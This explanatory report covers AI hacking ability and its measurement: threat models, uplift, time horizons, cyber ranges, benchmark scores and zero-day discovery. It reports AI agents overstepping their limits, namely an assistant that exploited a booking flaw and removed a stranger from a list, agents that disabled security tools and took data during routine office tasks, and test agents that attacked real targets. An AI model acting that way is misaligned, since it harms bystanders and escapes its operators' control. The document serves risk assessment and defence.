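# AI agents and cyberattacks: the evidence, and why governments watch hacking more closely than autonomy

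## Two ways of describing the threat

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, disrupt or steal from a computer system without its owner's permission. Criminals carry out cyberattacks for money, and states use them for espionage and sabotage. For decades people planned and steered the work, while software did the repetitive parts. Since 2025 some attackers have handed much of it to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with limited human direction. Agents have also broken into systems that nobody asked them to attack.

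Officials and researchers describe the danger using two threat models, or accounts of who or what might cause harm and how. In the cyber-only threat model, the danger is a malicious person who uses AI to break into computers, and tests of hacking skill measure it. In the broader agentic threat model, the danger is what autonomous agents can do in any field, with or without a malicious person behind them. A government that holds the cyber-only view will test how well models hack and try to keep malicious people from using the ones that hack best. One that holds the broader view must also examine what agents do when their users mean no harm.

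### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide an attack into stages, more or less finely. The defence company Lockheed Martin counts seven, while a leaflet for the public, Highland Council's *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, has four. A simple version runs as follows:

- Reconnaissance. The attacker chooses a target and learns what systems it runs and who works there. Public documents and websites supply much of this.
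- Entry. The attacker gains a first foothold, either by deceiving an employee or through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A working way of using a vulnerability is an exploit. A vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it is a zero-day.
- Wider access. The first machine seldom holds what the attacker came for, so the attacker moves to others, acquires more powers on the network and tries to stay unnoticed.
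- Objective. The attacker copies data, locks it for ransom or damages the system.

Some of the work in a cyberattack has always needed skilled people. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, used timelines of real breaches and expert estimates to compare the relative cost of each stage in past attacks. Complex attacks had largely been limited to well-resourced groups because they involved finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits and deceiving staff in sophisticated ways. An expert could take months to find a single zero-day. Some of the work after the break-in also needs skill. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) lists examining large amounts of stolen data among the jobs that normally require teams of sophisticated hackers.

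The hardest stage matters most, because an attack that fails at one stage usually fails altogether. Suppose, with invented figures, that a newcomer has a 90% chance of success at each of three stages and a 1% chance at the fourth. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the attack is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.7%. Raising the three easy stages to 100% increases that only to 1%, while raising the hard stage to 50% increases it to about 36%. An AI model that helps only with the hardest stage can therefore change the outcome far more than one that helps with all the others.

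### From language model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold (also called a harness), software that gives the model memory, repeated attempts, and tools such as a web browser or a way to run commands on a computer.

The scaffold runs the model in a loop. According to *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, the model plans, selects a tool, acts and evaluates the result before moving on to the next action. It can take dozens of actions in a row without human input. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a fixed workflow or a single prompt by this loop.

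The same model can perform very differently depending on this setup. Testers choose the scaffold and the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write while working on a task. They can also limit the number of commands, as Rodriguez and colleagues did when they stopped their model after 30 per exercise. The same model might score better under looser limits. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to bring out greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

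Autonomy is how much of a task a system completes without human decisions. It depends partly on the model and partly on the operator, who can make an agent pause for approval at every step or let it run. Researchers often express the model's part as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours.

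### Adviser, operator and unordered attack

AI can play three parts in an attack. As an adviser, it answers a human attacker's questions and writes code on request, while the human decides on each step and carries it out. Safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful use of a deployed model) can therefore act on each request.

When the AI is an operator, it runs the attack for a human. The usual example is an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used an agent to target about 30 organisations. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic analysis, describes this arrangement as "human intent, AI execution". People set the strategy and directed the final removal of data, and the agent did most of the work in between. Some researchers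 doubt that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic reported, according to the Congressional Research Service, but nobody disputes that a person intended the break-ins.

An AI agent can also carry out an attack that nobody ordered. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw and used it to book classes months beyond the system's normal limit. When the man asked to move up a waiting list, the assistant found that one customer could cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

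Something similar has happened under laboratory conditions. For *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, the AI security company Irregular gave agents routine office work in a simulated corporate network, such as document research and maintaining backups. Agents found and exploited vulnerabilities, disabled security tools and copied data out, although no prompt told them to attack anything. The experiments show that ordinary tools and instructions can lead to this behaviour. They do not measure how often this happens in real offices, because Irregular designed the scenarios.

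Csernatoni and Pawlak trace the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for reaching a goal. If the reward depends only on success, training reinforces forbidden methods that work, such as breaking into a computer system, as much as permitted ones.

It can be unclear whether an operator ordered an attack. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a routine hacking test with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in the test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had asked the agents to hack, but not to attack those targets. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to talk of AI "going rogue" in such cases. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell told Scientific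 American. The objection is a good one when the agent was assigned to find exploits, but it has much less force when the task was a gym booking.

### What each threat model takes in

The cyber-only threat model covers AI as adviser and AI as operator, since both start with a person who wants to break into a system. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that agents that detect zero-days benefit society when responsible defenders control them but "pose significant risks if used by malicious actors".

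The broader agentic threat model also includes attacks that no person ordered and dangers other than hacking. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) test models for cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, meaning an agent's ability to install a working copy of itself on another machine. An agent could do serious damage through any of the last four without exploiting a vulnerability.

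The most extreme case in the broader threat model is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot readily stop them. Definitions differ in how severe the situation must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The fitness-class assistant meets neither definition, because its owner could have switched it off. An attack that nobody ordered is a small-scale failure of control, and most such attacks would not escalate further.

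Hacking skill belongs to both threat models, which makes them easy to confuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* places cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, but it also discusses offensive cyber capability as a way a system might keep people from regaining control. The Singapore document likewise lists agents with high cyber autonomy under loss of control. The threat models differ in what else they require. For loss of control, *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that provides the access and opportunity. A hacking test provides evidence about capabilities, but it doesn't directly measure propensity and cannot show what access a business will give its agents next year.

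The defences also overlap only in part. Fixing the booking system would have stopped both the Australian assistant and a malicious customer. But a filter for malicious requests would not have flagged the assistant's user, because he just wanted to go to the gym.

### Uplift

How much does AI add to what an attacker could do anyway? The usual word for the answer is uplift, and the definition that best fits a human attacker is a difference between two probabilities:

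Uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success with the best other tools)

Savings in time or cost need a separate measure, since a person may work far faster without succeeding more often. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks.

"Uplift" has no settled meaning across organisations. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while AISI reserves it for bad actors and harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human. Many companies' danger thresholds refer to an increase in human capabilities without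 specifying whether the human in the comparison already has some AI. A new model's uplift may be large compared with a search engine but small compared with last year's freely downloadable models, and the second comparison is the one that matters to a company deciding whether a release would make things worse.

The numbers in the following example are all invented. A novice and an expert each try to retrieve a marked file from simulated company networks. Each attempt takes the hours shown, whether or not it succeeds.

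| Invented figures | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the best other tools | 2% | 80% |
| Success rate with AI | 32% | 85% |
| Uplift in success rate | 30 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Hours per attempt with the best other tools | 40 | 30 |
| Hours per attempt with AI | 40 | 6 |
| Expected successes in 120 hours with the best other tools | 0.06 | 3.2 |
| Expected successes in 120 hours with AI | 0.96 | 17 |

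The novice's success rate rises six times as much as the expert's. The expert gains mainly speed, but adds more intrusions, almost 14 in 120 hours compared with 0.9 for the novice. About 15 such novices would add as many intrusions as one expert. Which group should worry a government more therefore depends on how many novices are willing to try, which uplift studies don't measure.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer a ratio, the performance of a human with AI divided by that of a human with only conventional tools. In the example, it is 16 for the novice and about 1.06 for the expert. The ratio has no units, so researchers can use it to compare tasks scored in different ways. If the person cannot do the task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability. However, the ratio can exaggerate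 small gains when success rates are low. An increase from 0.1% to 1.6% also gives a ratio of 16, though the attacker still fails more than 98% of the time.

They also ask for a third group in every experiment, in which the AI works alone. Suppose the agent in the invented example retrieves the file 30% of the time without human help. Almost all of the novice's 32% would then be the agent's work, and the person would add two percentage points.

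### Why uplift and autonomy come apart

Uplift and autonomy are separate measures, so a more autonomous model does not always give an attacker more help. A model that finds one zero-day for a team of professionals, who do everything else by hand, gives them great uplift with little autonomy. An agent that breaks into a badly protected network from start to finish is highly autonomous, but it adds nothing to the attacker's success rate if a free scanning tool would have got the same person in. If no one ordered the attack, the uplift formula cannot be applied, because there is no human attacker whose chances with and without the model could be compared.

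Guru and colleagues scored the risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The 2025 espionage group received the maximum score, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its scaffold let the agent link the stages of an attack together. The score combines Anthropic's assessments of the actor, the model's contribution and the impact. It does not compare the model with other tools, so it is better evidence about autonomy than about uplift.

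Liu and colleagues treat uplift and autonomy as separate risks, and they use capture-the-flag tasks to test for uplift and complete simulated attacks to test for autonomy. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking exercise in which the solver must retrieve a hidden piece of text. In their experiments, however, agents attempted these tasks with no human participant, so a high score shows that the model has skills a person might draw on. Only a comparison between people who use the model and people who use other tools can show whether the model helps them do better.

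### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can draw on seven main kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question. In the table, a "cyber range" means a simulated computer network where testers can safely try a whole attack.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Does a model have a particular hacking skill? | Whether it can combine skills in a long attack |
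| Cyber ranges | Can an agent complete a whole intrusion? | How it would fare against real networks and alert defenders |
| Searches for flaws in real software | Can a model find or exploit vulnerabilities that no tester planted? | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Trials with human participants | How much does AI raise people's success or speed? | Results for other people, tasks and newer models |
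| Records of attacks by people using AI | What do attackers use AI for? | What they would have managed without it |
| Reports of unordered attacks | Do agents attack without instructions, and in what circumstances? | How often it happens |
| Expert forecasts and risk models | How much harm might follow, and how soon? | Whether the assumptions are right |

Trials with people come closest to measuring uplift as the formula defines it, but they are slow and usually small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a trial of biology work done on computers, recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy for the written tasks and 47 people with technical backgrounds for the coding tasks, most of whom did only one task each. Participants in the group without AI may secretly use it, and a developer may update the model partway through the trial. *Principles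 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating any one trial as information about a specific combination of people, task and model.

Attack records involve real criminals and victims, which tests of AI models do not, but they lack the comparison group that a test can include. If recorded attacks increase after a capable model comes out, AI may be the reason, or defenders may have become better at noticing attacks. Safeguards also make the two kinds of evidence harder to compare, because testers often switch them off to find out what a model can do, while most attackers who use a company's model have to get past them.

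## Tests on set tasks and simulated networks

Most measurements of AI hacking ability come from tests in which an agent works without human help, usually against a target that nobody is defending. As models improved, testers moved from short exercises to whole simulated networks.

### Capture-the-flag scores

AISI's suite of short exercises has 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. They cover skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). The average pass rate on expert-level tasks was 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The gap between the top two is too small to show which is better at hacking. GPT-5.5's lead of 19 percentage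 points over GPT-5.4, an earlier model from the same company, is more informative.

These tasks are cheap to run and easy to mark, because the agent either retrieves the hidden text or doesn't. They are also unlike real attacks. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) criticised them as unrealistic and too simple, and for leaving out most of the monitoring that defenders use. The agent also knows that the hidden text exists and that someone has left a way to reach it, which a real attacker cannot assume.

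Findings about what models cannot do go out of date quickly. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models available up to the end of January 2026 on a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. The models solved easy and medium-difficulty tasks fast but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complicated reverse engineering. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they rarely corrected their own errors. A few months later, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were passing about 70% of AISI's expert-level tasks, though the two sets of tasks differ, so the scores are not directly comparable.

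### How AISI estimates time horizons

A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so AISI converts its results into time horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method. AISI first establishes how long a human expert would need for each task. It timed people on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. An agent with a simple scaffold then attempts every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens on each. AISI uses the success rates on shorter and longer tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time.

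Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on tasks like those in the suite. This means it would complete about 80% of such tasks that take a person 16 minutes, however long the agent itself takes. It would also complete some one-hour tasks, but less reliably.

To describe progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. If H0 is the horizon at the start and d is the number of months it takes to double, the horizon after t months is:

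H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Starting from 16 minutes, the two rates give quite different results:

| Months after the start | Horizon if it doubles every 8 months | Horizon if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 45 minutes | 16 × 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 94 minutes |
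| 24 | 16 × 2^(24/8) = 128 minutes | 16 × 2^(24/4.7) ≈ 9 hours |

After one year, the faster rate gives a horizon about twice as long as the slower rate does, and after two years more than four times as long. A modest error in the doubling time therefore makes a long forecast badly wrong, and AISI says its curve is not a prediction. The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, though, since leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results for software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar 4.2 months.

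### Why the newest models outran the suite

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded both trends. AISI first reported on Mythos Preview in April 2026, just over six months after Sonnet 4.5's release. At the faster rate, the horizon would have grown from 16 minutes to about 40 minutes by then. But Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's longest tasks, which take experts between 8 and 12 hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt.

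AISI has no firm figure for either model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%. Measuring it requires tasks that the model fails at least one time in five, and neither model failed that often on the longest tasks. Their true horizons could be slightly or far beyond the end of the suite. Only six tasks last eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. A different six might have produced a noticeably different estimate. AISI does not know whether the two models represent a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

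### The effect of token budgets

The limit of 2.5 million tokens is deliberately low. AISI keeps it fixed so that results from different years remain comparable and models still fail at some tasks. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 completed all but one of the long tasks every time, and it succeeded on every attempt at the remaining one when the limit was removed.

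AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its tests on simulated networks, and it found that performance would probably still improve with more. Recent models gain the most from a higher limit. Tests with a fixed limit therefore underestimate each new model's ability by more than the last one's, and what an attacker could achieve may be growing faster than the results suggest.

Attackers set their own budgets, and token costs have not been much of an obstacle. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026 that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65 (cited in Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

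### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two cyber ranges simulate small networks that nobody is defending, and the agent starts with a foothold inside. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery.

In March 2026 the NCSC reported that no public model had completed its simulated company attack. Over 18 months, the best models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the steps. Their performance dropped sharply in some phases, such as reverse engineering and work that required managing several processes at once. The following month, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones.

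A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10. The earlier version had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. GPT-5.5 also reached 3 of 10, up from 2 of 10 in AISI's first test of it. With only ten attempts, six successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so the first completion of each cyber range is firmer evidence than the models' ranking. AISI notes that the improvement came without a new model release. A test of one version may therefore understate what a later version can do under the same name.

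Completion rates can rise suddenly even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose that every step has the same chance of success, p, and that a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then p^32:

- With p = 0.95, the chance is 0.95^32, or about 19%.
- With p = 0.98, the chance is 0.98^32, or about 52%.

Raising the agent's reliability by three percentage points per step makes the attack almost three times as likely to succeed. By the same arithmetic, an agent whose reliability per step rose from about 96.3% to 98.4% would complete the attack in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3. An observer who counts only completed attacks would see no progress for a long time and then a sudden increase.

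The formula is only an illustration, because agents can retry failed steps. Suppose an agent succeeds on 78% of its tries at a step, and each try is independent. With two tries per step, it gets through 95% of steps and completes the range about 20% of the time. A third try raises those figures to 99% and 71%, although the agent is no more skilled. A larger token budget allows more of these tries. Real steps also differ in difficulty, as the NCSC's results suggest, so failures concentrate at a few hard steps, and an agent that improves at the easy ones may not complete the range any more often.

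### Zero Energy

Another weakness of the early ranges as evidence was that AISI had built a way in for models to find. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. AISI spent five months building it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's corporate, management and research systems are separate, its administrators use a dedicated workstation, and security software on the machines blocks known threats.

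AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

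GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest solution took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit that AISI sets for its time horizons. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes do not prove perfect reliability.

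AISI told the agents to gain administrator control of the research systems, but not how to do it. The agents formed and tested hypotheses about the network, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this in its earlier ranges. An ordinary scanning program could not have done the same, because it checks for known flaws.

The agents were supposed to start outside the protected network, on a machine with a connection but no login details. An error in a router's setup let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The Zero Energy results are therefore weaker evidence about the first stage of an attack than about the later ones. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed every time, so the range wasn't easy even with the error.

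Several other conditions favoured the agents. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as testers often do. It had turned off a Windows security feature, which did not work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Above all, no person or AI system was responding to alarms. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would have given a competent security team many chances to notice the intruder and disconnect it.

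In other ways the range may have been harder to attack than a typical company. It had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that real organisations accumulate. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-run campaigns observed so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and missing updates. Many companies have those weaknesses, while Zero Energy followed much of the standard advice. But Zero Energy was also small and kept everything on its own premises, whereas most organisations depend on cloud services. It is hard to say whether an average company would take more or less time to breach.

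AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold. One of the criteria for that threshold is carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote of the range, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." It took five months to build, slightly longer than models' horizons take to double, according to AISI's February estimate. Unless testers can build tests faster, models will often be too capable for a test by the time it is finished.

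### AgentCyberRange and PACEbench

AISI has not released The Last Ones, so outsiders cannot run it to check AISI's results. Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai built an open alternative, described in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (2026). The first part tests whether an agent can break in, using 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. The second tests what an agent does once it is inside, using eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. Only 43 of those machines are on a useful attack route, and the other 113 are there to waste an attacker's time.

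GPT-5.5 did best of the six agents tested. Given only a starting address, it exploited 16.1% of the web vulnerabilities and completed 31.7% of the tasks inside networks, averaged over three attempts. Counting a task as solved if any of the three attempts worked raises the figures to 28.2% and 43.9%. These higher figures are more relevant to an attacker who can repeat an attack. GPT-5.5 found 31 web vulnerabilities at least once, but only 17 of them in more than one attempt.

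Finding a vulnerability was often harder than exploiting it. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions from the starting page but 11% of those six away. When the testers told it where to look and what kind of flaw to expect, its success rate on web applications doubled to 33.0%. Similar hints raised its score inside networks to 46.3%. A human expert steering an agent might provide some of the same benefit, though the testers already knew the answers.

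Inside the networks, agents spent many steps on machines with nothing to exploit and overlooked useful information. In one failed attack, an agent took over a company's internal wiki but never systematically searched it for the login details that would have opened the next system, a step human intruders regularly take. Liu, Dai and colleagues conclude that the agents they tested could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

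That conclusion is now dated, and the test conditions were strict. An agent had at most 500 steps and two hours for a task inside a network. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of Zero Energy took more than four hours, so it would have failed every time under a two-hour limit.

Liu, Yu and colleagues test autonomy with simulated attacks from a third set, PACEbench. The agent has to analyse a vulnerability and produce a working exploit without human help. The February 2026 edition added 17 cases, bringing the total to 32 environments across four scenarios. PACEbench's designers argue that a test of autonomy should cover the whole course of an attack and include defensive countermeasures, because an agent that can carry out a known procedure may still be unable to change its approach when something blocks it.

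### One model, several scores

A model has no single level of hacking ability that every test measures. GPT-5.5's results range from near-perfect to poor:

| Test | GPT-5.5's result |
|---|---|
| AISI's six longest tasks, with 2.5 million tokens each | 100% on five of the six |
| AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks | 71.4% average pass rate |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| AgentCyberRange, tasks inside networks | 31.7% |
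| AgentCyberRange, web applications | 16.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same spread. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it solved all 22 of the medium and hard single-skill challenges at least once, 7 of 11 long scenarios, and 19 of 197 challenges in the most difficult suite. The model can look dangerous or harmless depending on which figure is quoted. Comparisons between models on the same test are more reliable, provided that the budget and scaffold are also the same.

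Even those comparisons can mislead, because a model's rank can depend on the software around it. Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, ranked 18 models by how far they got in attacking a network. Mythos scored 80, ahead of Grok-4.5 on 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 46, and was the only model to break in without a stolen employee login. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Booz Allen then paired Sonnet 5 with a scaffold built for attacks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that this inexpensive addition was enough to upset the ranking. A government that restricts only the top-ranked models would be relying on nobody else building good scaffolds for the others.

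### An open-weight model: Kimi K3

Most of the models above run on their developers' computers, so the developers can monitor users and cut them off. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and try to remove its safeguards. The strongest open-weight model therefore indicates what attackers can use without any company's permission.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced one such model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the full model by 27 July. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, released a joint assessment on 23 July. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, which stay on their developers' computers, did so six or seven times in ten.

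Kimi K3 was further behind in writing exploits. The assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. But it never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41.

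Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that complete attacks against weakly defended networks are no longer limited to a few closed models. One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, but it shows that the model can complete such an attack. An attacker with a downloaded model can also keep trying. If the true rate were 10% and attempts were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time.

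The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The closed models ran with their system-level safeguards disabled, so the comparison measures what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. An attacker may find a weaker model that complies more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

In March the NCSC said the best public models completed just over half of a simulated attack on a company. In July the open-weight model Kimi K3 also averaged just over half. If the two simulations were equally hard, Kimi K3 was roughly four months behind the best public models, and further behind the unreleased ones.

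### Tests with defenders

Few published tests include human or automated defenders. AgentCyberRange is a partial exception. Some of its networks have antivirus software and honeypots, which are fake systems that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. Others restart machines from time to time, so the agent has to keep its access after a restart. In selected networks, a second AI agent defends by responding to suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins.

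Antivirus software alone did not stop the strongest agents. When it removed one of their tools, they could alter the tool and regain access. But they repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. The NCSC similarly described the models of early 2026 as noisy and fairly easy to detect.

AI agents may be improving more slowly at evading detection than at other hacking skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several kinds of short challenge. The newer model's average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94%, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. In evading detection, it was 52%, up from 51%. This is only one comparison between two models from one developer, but success at evasion barely rose, even though it had far more room to improve than the other skills.

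Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This can be consistent with its success in Zero Energy, since "hardened" has no standard meaning. Zero Energy had strong security controls, but also a misconfigured router and nobody on watch. Irregular's finding is a reason not to treat Zero Energy as representative of the best-protected systems.

Noise may be decisive in protecting a single valuable target with a good security team, but an attacker who doesn't care which company falls victim can move on to another. Suppose defenders stop 90% of attacks, an invented figure, and each attempt costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy. A hundred attempts would cost $16,800 and produce about ten successful intrusions. A range with one network and one defender can measure the share of attacks that defenders stop, but it provides little evidence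 of how many attempts criminals would make or how quickly defenders would warn one another.

Zero Energy had no human participants, so it does not measure uplift either. AISI suggests that a human guide, a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve the agents' results.

AISI used to give agents internet access in some tests because real attackers have it. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in a July 2026 test acted against real people and organisations (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and with staff or systems monitoring the tests as they run. An agent under those limits may lack tools that a criminal would give it, so the tests could understate what it would do in a real attack.

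## Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

The designer of an exercise or a simulated network decides in advance what an agent can find there, but nobody planted the flaws in widely used software. Years of testing have removed most of the easy ones from the best-known programs, so a model that finds a new flaw in one of them has found something the developers and many outside researchers missed.

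Success at finding zero-days is also less likely to come from memory. Models train on public text that describes known vulnerabilities, so a high score on old flaws may partly reflect what a model has read. That text doesn't describe zero-days, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical report on the model. Testers can also often check a finding by machine, because many serious flaws make a program misuse the computer's memory, which standard tools detect reliably. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 112 flaws that Anthropic sent to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all of them were real.

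### From flaw to attack

Finding a vulnerability, building an exploit and using it against a live target are separate achievements. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many large video services rely on, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but failed to produce a working exploit for it.

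A live target adds further obstacles. The attacker must reach the vulnerable program, get past other layers of protection and avoid detection, and the owner may already have installed a fix. Tests on real software usually leave out these obstacles, because the tester runs a copy of the program on an isolated machine. Such tests are good evidence that a model can produce exploits, but weaker evidence of how many break-ins would follow.

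### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. To find zero-days, researchers gave the model a program and its source code, asked it in a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability, and let it work on its own. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning, but nobody measured what they could have done with other tools.

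The oldest flaw was a 27-year-old bug that would have let a remote attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Anthropic could not have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, so a fairer estimate is a few hundred dollars per finding.

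The clearest comparison between Mythos Preview and an earlier model comes from Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs programs inside web pages, and Mozilla had since fixed them. Anthropic then gave each model 250 attempts to turn those flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice (0.8%) and Mythos Preview 181 times (72.4%).

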